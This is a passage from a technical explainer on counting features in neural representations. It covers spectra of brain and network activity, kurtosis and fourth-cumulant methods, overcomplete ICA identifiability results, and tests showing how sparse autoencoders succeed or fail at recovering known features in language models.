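The human exponent is not directly comparable with the mouse one. Gauthaman and colleagues caution that it depends on the estimator. fMRI also averages over the neurons in each block of tissue, which would weaken finer patterns and could steepen the spectrum. Gauthaman and colleagues found a similar slope in a frontal region outside the visual system, which makes an explanation specific to visual coding less likely, although the signal there was about ten times weaker. The number of features the brain represents can't be inferred from the spectrum either, because each block can mix the activity of many features before the analysis begins.

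### Why a sparse code could be flat, and usually isn't

The decay in visual cortex surprised some neuroscientists because a long-standing theory holds that sensory areas use sparse codes, in which each neuron responds only to the rare images that contain its preferred feature. Humphries points out that in a pure sparse code, no combination of neurons would be active together more consistently than any other, so the spectrum would be nearly flat. The power law in mouse cortex contradicts this prediction, and Humphries suggests that the responses are medium-dimensional.

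The prediction assumes that the features are sparse and uncorrelated, that they have equal variances, and that the neurons share the variance evenly. The cortical spectrum is therefore evidence against a code of uncorrelated features with equal variances, but it is compatible with a sparse code whose features differ in frequency or tend to occur together.

Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024), in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, built a model that produces a nearly flat spectrum. They trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden neurons on images from simulated environments. One kind was trained only to reconstruct its input. The other, which they call sparse, was also trained to keep the activities of its neurons uncorrelated and equally strong. The sparse autoencoder's neurons came to resemble place cells, which fire only in particular locations and are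 found in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation.

The autoencoders that only reconstructed images had exponents close to 1, as in mouse cortex, although nothing in their training explicitly rewarded a smooth code. The sparse ones had an almost flat spectrum. This is weak evidence that sparsity flattens spectra, because the training penalty flattened them directly by pushing the matrix of co-activations between neurons towards the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all equal.

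The model gives more information about feature directions. In the sparse autoencoders, the hidden neurons were almost uncorrelated, but the decoder weights that turn their activity back into images were far from perpendicular. In the autoencoders trained only to reconstruct, the decoder weights were close to perpendicular. A linear decoder recovered the animal's position about equally well from both kinds of network, so the large difference between their spectra did not reflect a difference in how much they represented about position.

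## Counting features with higher-order statistics and sparse dictionaries

Codes with very different numbers of features can have the same covariance matrix, which is computed only from products of two neurons' activities. Statistics computed from products of three or four activities contain more information, and if the features are independent, these statistics can be used to find both the number of features and their directions.

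### One term for every feature

The fourth cumulant of a variable z with mean zero is

κ(z) = E[z⁴] − 3(E[z²])²

The fourth cumulant of a variable z is zero if z is Gaussian and large if z is usually zero and occasionally far from it. Dividing the fourth cumulant by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis. Multiplying z by a constant a multiplies its fourth cumulant by a⁴, and the fourth cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their fourth cumulants. Independence means that the value of one feature gives no information about the others, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation.

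Let κ_i be the fourth cumulant of feature i. The projection of the activations onto a unit vector u then has the fourth cumulant

κ(uᵀx) = Σ_i κ_i (uᵀw_i)⁴

Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state this for all directions at once. The fourth cumulant of the whole layer is a four-index array equal to the sum over i of κ_i times the fourth tensor power of w_i, which is the array of all products of four coordinates of w_i. The covariance has the same form, with v_i in place of κ_i and products of two coordinates instead of four.

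Fourth-order statistics can distinguish codes that have the same covariance. For example, the three features at 120 degrees in a plane, each active on 10% of inputs and uniform on [0, 1] when active, have the same covariance as two perpendicular features that are each active on about 15.7% of inputs. The three features have an excess kurtosis of 6.6 in every direction, while the perpendicular pair has 6.8 along each feature direction and 3.4 halfway between them. A Gaussian with the same covariance has zero excess kurtosis in every direction.

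A pentagon of features that are active on 6.7% of inputs, with values up to 0.93, has the same covariance and fourth cumulant as the triangle. The third cumulant, E[z³] for a centred variable, distinguishes them because it peaks along the triangle's three feature directions and is zero in every direction for the pentagon.

### The kurtosis of a layer with 100,000 features

As an example, 100,000 features might lie in random directions in 1,000 dimensions, each active with probability p = 0.001 and uniform on [0, 1] when active. For small p, a feature has a fourth cumulant of about p/5 and a variance of about p/3, so its excess kurtosis is about 9/(5p), or 1,800 here. Projections of the activations are far closer to Gaussian, because each one sums many features.

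Along a random direction, each squared overlap averages 1/d and each fourth power averages about 3/d². The excess kurtosis is therefore

3(n/d²)(p/5) / ((n/d)(p/3))² = 5.4/(np)

which is about 0.05. The number of features appears only in the product np, the mean number of active features, which is 100 here. A million features with p = 0.0001 would give the same value.

Along the direction of one of the features, that feature contributes its full fourth cumulant, and the others add about as much as they would along a random direction. This gives

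1,800 × (1 + 3n/d²) / (1 + n/d)²

or about 0.23. Unlike the value along a random direction, this one does change with n when np stays fixed. The table compares four layers of 1,000 neurons that all have 100 active features on average.

| Features | Activity probability | Participation ratio | Excess kurtosis, random direction | Excess kurtosis, feature direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
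| 1,000, perpendicular | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.040 | 13.3 | 334 |
| 10,000, random | 0.01 | 909 | 0.052 | 1.49 | 28 |
| 100,000, random | 0.001 | 990 | 0.054 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000, random | 0.0001 | 999 | 0.054 | 0.072 | 1.3 |

When n is much larger than d, the ratio is about 1 + d²/(3n), and solving for n gives

n ≈ d² / (3(ratio − 1))

For the third row, where the unrounded ratio is 4.25, the formula gives about 103,000 features. It is much less sensitive to noise than inverting the participation ratio. Gaussian noise with as much variance as the signal in every direction cuts both kurtosis values to about a quarter but barely changes their ratio, while the same noise makes the participation-ratio estimate four times too large.

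The formula assumes that all features are alike. In the third layer, a feature ten times rarer than the rest would raise the kurtosis along its own direction by only 0.018 instead of 0.18. Rare features are therefore hard to detect in the fourth cumulant, as they are in the spectrum.

Kurtosis along random directions is also not enough to show that a layer has sparse features. If the variance is spread evenly, the average kurtosis over all directions depends only on how much the squared length of the activation vector varies between inputs. A layer with Gaussian activations and no sparse features could give the same 0.05 if it scaled those activations up on some inputs and down on others.

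Finding the feature directions is harder than measuring the kurtosis along a known one. With N samples, the standard error of the kurtosis along a fixed direction is about √(24/N), or 0.005 for a million samples. A search over all directions can have a much larger error because it can overfit the sample. If u points at one of the activation vectors, that vector alone adds about d²/N to the measured kurtosis. For a million samples in 1,000 dimensions, this is 1, more than four times the true value along a feature direction. The feature directions have the highest measured kurtosis only when N is well above four million.

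### When the fourth cumulant determines the features

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent sources from their mixtures. Classical ICA assumes at most as many sources as measured variables. Superposition is the overcomplete case, with more sources than variables, and Wang and Seigal worked out when the directions of the sources can be recovered in this case.

If the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, n generic feature directions in d neurons are identifiable, up to order and scale, when n is at most d(d − 1)/2. For 1,000 neurons, that limit is 499,500 features. "Generic" excludes arrangements that satisfy special equations. Random directions are generic with probability 1, but the result does not guarantee identifiability for a tight frame or a regular polygon.

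Wang and Seigal also proved that, within the same limit, the covariance and the fourth cumulant are enough to find the source directions if every non-Gaussian source has a nonzero fourth cumulant. The Gaussian source's fourth cumulant is zero, so the fourth cumulant of the data is a sum with one term for each non-Gaussian source. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical symmetric array with four indices needs about 42 million such terms, and a generic sum of far fewer terms can be split into them in only one way. The split gives the directions of all the non-Gaussian sources. Only one direction for the Gaussian source is then consistent with the covariance.

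The limit near d²/2 comes from that last step. An older theorem that Wang and Seigal cite guarantees identifiability for any number of sources, as long as none is Gaussian and no two directions are parallel. But it relies on the full distribution of the activations, not just on two cumulants. Noise in all 1,000 directions counts as 1,000 Gaussian sources, whose directions nobody can recover, but the directions of the non-Gaussian features are still uniquely determined.

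One way to use the fourth cumulant brings back the idea of counting eigenvalues. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, trace it to work by Cardoso in 1991. Rearrange the array with four indices into a matrix with one row and one column for every pair of neurons. For independent features this matrix is

M = Σ_i κ_i a_i a_iᵀ

where a_i lists all products of two coordinates of w_i. This has the same form as C, but the vectors a_i lie in a space of d(d + 1)/2 dimensions. The rank of M is therefore n for generic directions, up to 500,500 features, whereas the rank of C stops at 1,000.

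The practical obstacles are large. The fourth cumulant of 1,000 neurons has about 42 billion distinct entries. Sampling errors make all the eigenvalues of M nonzero, so a researcher has to separate the real ones from those caused by noise. Anandkumar and colleagues note that many basic operations on general tensors, such as finding the best approximation by a single term, are NP-hard, so no known algorithm does them efficiently in all cases. The methods with guarantees mostly cover perpendicular directions.

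The assumption most likely to fail in trained networks is that features are independent. Features that tend to occur together add cross terms to the fourth cumulant, so the number of terms no longer equals the number of features.

### Identifiable but hard to estimate

An identifiability theorem assumes that the distribution of the activations is known exactly. In *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how many samples an estimate needs in a case where almost everything is known in advance.

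Xiao and colleagues mix q independent sources into two dimensions along equally spaced lines. The estimator is given the number of sources, their distribution, and the spacing and length of the lines, so only the rotation of the whole arrangement is unknown. For ten sources the lines are 18 degrees apart, so the rotation matters only up to multiples of 18 degrees. Any estimator needs at least about 60 million samples to achieve an error below 4.5 degrees with a probability of at least 75% for every rotation. Xiao and colleagues also give an estimator that achieves this with at most about 15 billion samples.

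The sources are clearly not Gaussian. Each has an excess kurtosis of 4, and every projection of the mixture has an excess kurtosis of 0.6. Because this value is the same in every direction, the fourth cumulant contains no information about the rotation. With q evenly spaced sources, the first cumulant that depends on the angle has order 2q, which is 20 for ten sources. Estimating averages of twentieth powers takes a very large number of samples.

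The required sample size grows exponentially with the number of sources. Xiao and colleagues calculated how fast the distributions for two different rotations approach each other. Their result implies that, for large q, each additional source multiplies the required sample size by between about 4.6 and 21. The exact factor is still unknown.

Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are a much easier case, because the fourth cumulant already varies with direction. The result matters for superposition because trained toy models tend to spread feature directions evenly, which reduces interference. The more evenly the directions are spread, the less the low-order cumulants depend on where they point. However, Xiao and colleagues assume symmetric sources, whose odd cumulants are zero. Features that are never negative are skewed, so the third cumulant reveals the directions for some arrangements,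 such as the triangle.

### Kurtosis in language models

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, measured the excess kurtosis of activations in three small language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. In every layer they compared 32,768 random directions, the learned directions of public sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the components that ICA found. Activations were close to Gaussian along the random directions, clearly less Gaussian along the SAE directions, and least Gaussian along the ICA components.

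A Gaussian distribution has no non-Gaussian directions, whatever its covariance, so the result rules out the layers containing only Gaussian noise with a suitable spectrum. The SAE directions are stronger evidence than the ICA directions, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions and is bound to find some, while the SAEs were trained only to reconstruct activations from a few directions at a time.

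The near-Gaussian activations along random directions are less informative because Liu and Han first scaled every activation vector to the same length. This removes the variation in length that raises the kurtosis along those directions, so we cannot use the formula 5.4/(np) to calculate the number of active features from their measurement.

Some of the ICA result could also come from overfitting the sample. With a million token positions, a direction that points at a single activation vector would have an excess kurtosis of about 0.6 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small and about 5 in the 2,304 of Gemma 2 2B. The GPT-2 components that Liu and Han examined closely have much higher values, including 298 for one that responds to the word "after" and 33 for one for scientific citations.

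Such values are hundreds of times larger than the 0.23 of the example layer. A feature as rare as those in the example would reach 298 only if it supplied about 40% of the variance along the direction used to read it. One would expect features this strong if feature variances are very unequal.

Expert annotators gave usable labels to 142 of 150 randomly chosen components, 127 of them with high confidence. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context to activate.

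ICA cannot count features in superposition. The version Liu and Han used whitens the activations and then rotates them, so it returns at most d components. They started each fit with d components and halved the number until almost all of them converged, so the final number measures how difficult the fit was.

### The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary

An SAE is not limited to d directions, because its dictionary can have many more units than the layer has neurons. Training minimizes the reconstruction error and either penalizes the total activity of the units or directly limits how many are active.

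The researcher sets the number of units in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before training, so that number does not measure how many features the model has. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 units on Gemma 2 2B, following the usual choice of 32 times the number of neurons. Shi and colleagues mention dictionaries of up to 33.5 million units for Claude 3 Sonnet. Counting only the units that ever activate does not solve the problem, as the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B showed.

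A larger dictionary often splits one unit into several more specific ones. This could mean that it separates features a smaller dictionary had merged, but splitting can also happen when there are no more features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data with just two features, drawn from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a random dictionary with 1,000 units had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two. The extra units can lower the loss by fitting the random scatter within each cloud.

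The sparsity penalty can also distort features that a dictionary has found. Suppose one feature represents words that begin with S and another represents the word "short", so the second occurs only with the first. A faithful dictionary activates two units on "short". But if the unit for "short" learns the sum of the two feature directions, the unit for S can stay inactive, and the reconstruction is just as good with fewer active units. Chanin and colleagues called this absorption and found a case in Gemma 2 2B, where a unit for words that begin with S did not activate on "short". A dictionary that is too small instead merges features that often occur together.

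Units of a trained dictionary may be divisible. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 units, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variance among the directions, using about four active units for each. By that measure, many of the original units are combinations of a smaller set of parts. Shi and colleagues point out that this test used only the directions and did not check which units function separately in the network.

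### An entropy-based count

Bereska and colleagues try to make the count less dependent on the dictionary by weighting each unit by its use. For each unit, they sum the sizes of its activations over all samples and divide by the total for all units. The number of effective features, F, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, as in the entropy-based effective rank. F can exceed d because it is computed from the activations of the dictionary units, not from the covariance of the neurons. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

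They tested it on 100 toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 20 features in five dimensions and varying sparsity. For each model, they computed a reference value from the known weights, trained an SAE with 40 units on the activations and calculated F. The correlation between F and the reference value was 0.94. This is good evidence that the measure ranks models correctly, but weaker evidence that any single count is right, because a correlation doesn't change if every count is off by the same factor.

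Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary size for networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task with a known bound on the number of meaningful features. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty it kept growing, which they attribute to feature splitting, and with a very strong one the SAE suppressed features. They conclude that F can be meaningfully compared only between networks with identical SAE settings.

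Even with a perfect dictionary, F would be below the true number of features when their frequencies are unequal. If features have activity probabilities proportional to 1/i and similar sizes when active, F is about 2,900 for 100,000 features and about 10,900 for a million. F therefore undercounts heavily, but it still responds to rare features, whereas the effective feature count n_eff, which sets the participation ratio, rises only from 89 to 126 in the same comparison.

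In the first feed-forward block of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 SAE units were active, but the weighted count F was 5,600. Elsewhere, the paper gives a figure of about 10,000 for the same block, so such a count depends heavily on how it is obtained.

Comparisons between networks can still be useful. Dropout reduced F by up to 50% in the small networks, with the largest reduction in narrow ones. This is consistent with dropout steepening spectra partly because a network under noise stops representing some features, although the two experiments used different networks and tasks.

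### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the direct way to test an SAE is to build activations from known features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each sample a sparse combination of about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 units and the correct average number of active units. They counted a feature as recovered if some unit's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

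When all features were equally frequent, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of units active on every input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, fixes the number of active units only on average over a batch, and it found three of the 3,200 features.

The data contained enough information to recover the features, because they were independent and numbered fewer than the 4,950 that Wang and Seigal's theorem allows for 100 dimensions. The success of TopK confirms this. The failures came from the training method and were hardly visible in the reconstruction error.

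Unequal feature frequencies made the task harder for every SAE type. When activity probabilities spanned more than four orders of magnitude, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An SAE with the right number of units can therefore still miss most of the features, especially the rare ones.

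*SynthSAEBench* is closer to a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with unequal frequencies, correlations and a hierarchy in which some features occur only with a parent feature. About 34 features are active at once. The SAEs have only 4,096 units, on the grounds that dictionaries for language models also have fewer units than there are true features.

The benchmark treats each unit as a detector for its best-matching feature and scores it with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects. The best SAE type reached about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations contain more information about the features than the SAEs extract. The matching-pursuit SAE, which picks its active units one after another, reconstructed the activations best but matched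 the features poorly. Its reconstructions even improved when the benchmark packed the features into fewer dimensions, because it had learned to exploit the interference between them.

Researchers studying real networks have to rely on indirect scores, which can also mislead. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested a perfect SAE on the same synthetic data, using the true directions and exact activations of the 4,096 most frequent features. Shi and colleagues report that one standard score ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

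Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem on language models. They trained SAEs while keeping either the unit directions or the weights that decide when a unit activates at, or close to, random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test of whether single units detect known concepts. Shi and colleagues found that random and trained directions did differ on another test, which measures whether editing a few units changes the model's behaviour as intended. An entropy-based count can be computed as easily for a dictionary with random directions as for a trained one, so it needs a check of this kind before it can be used as evidence about the network's own features.
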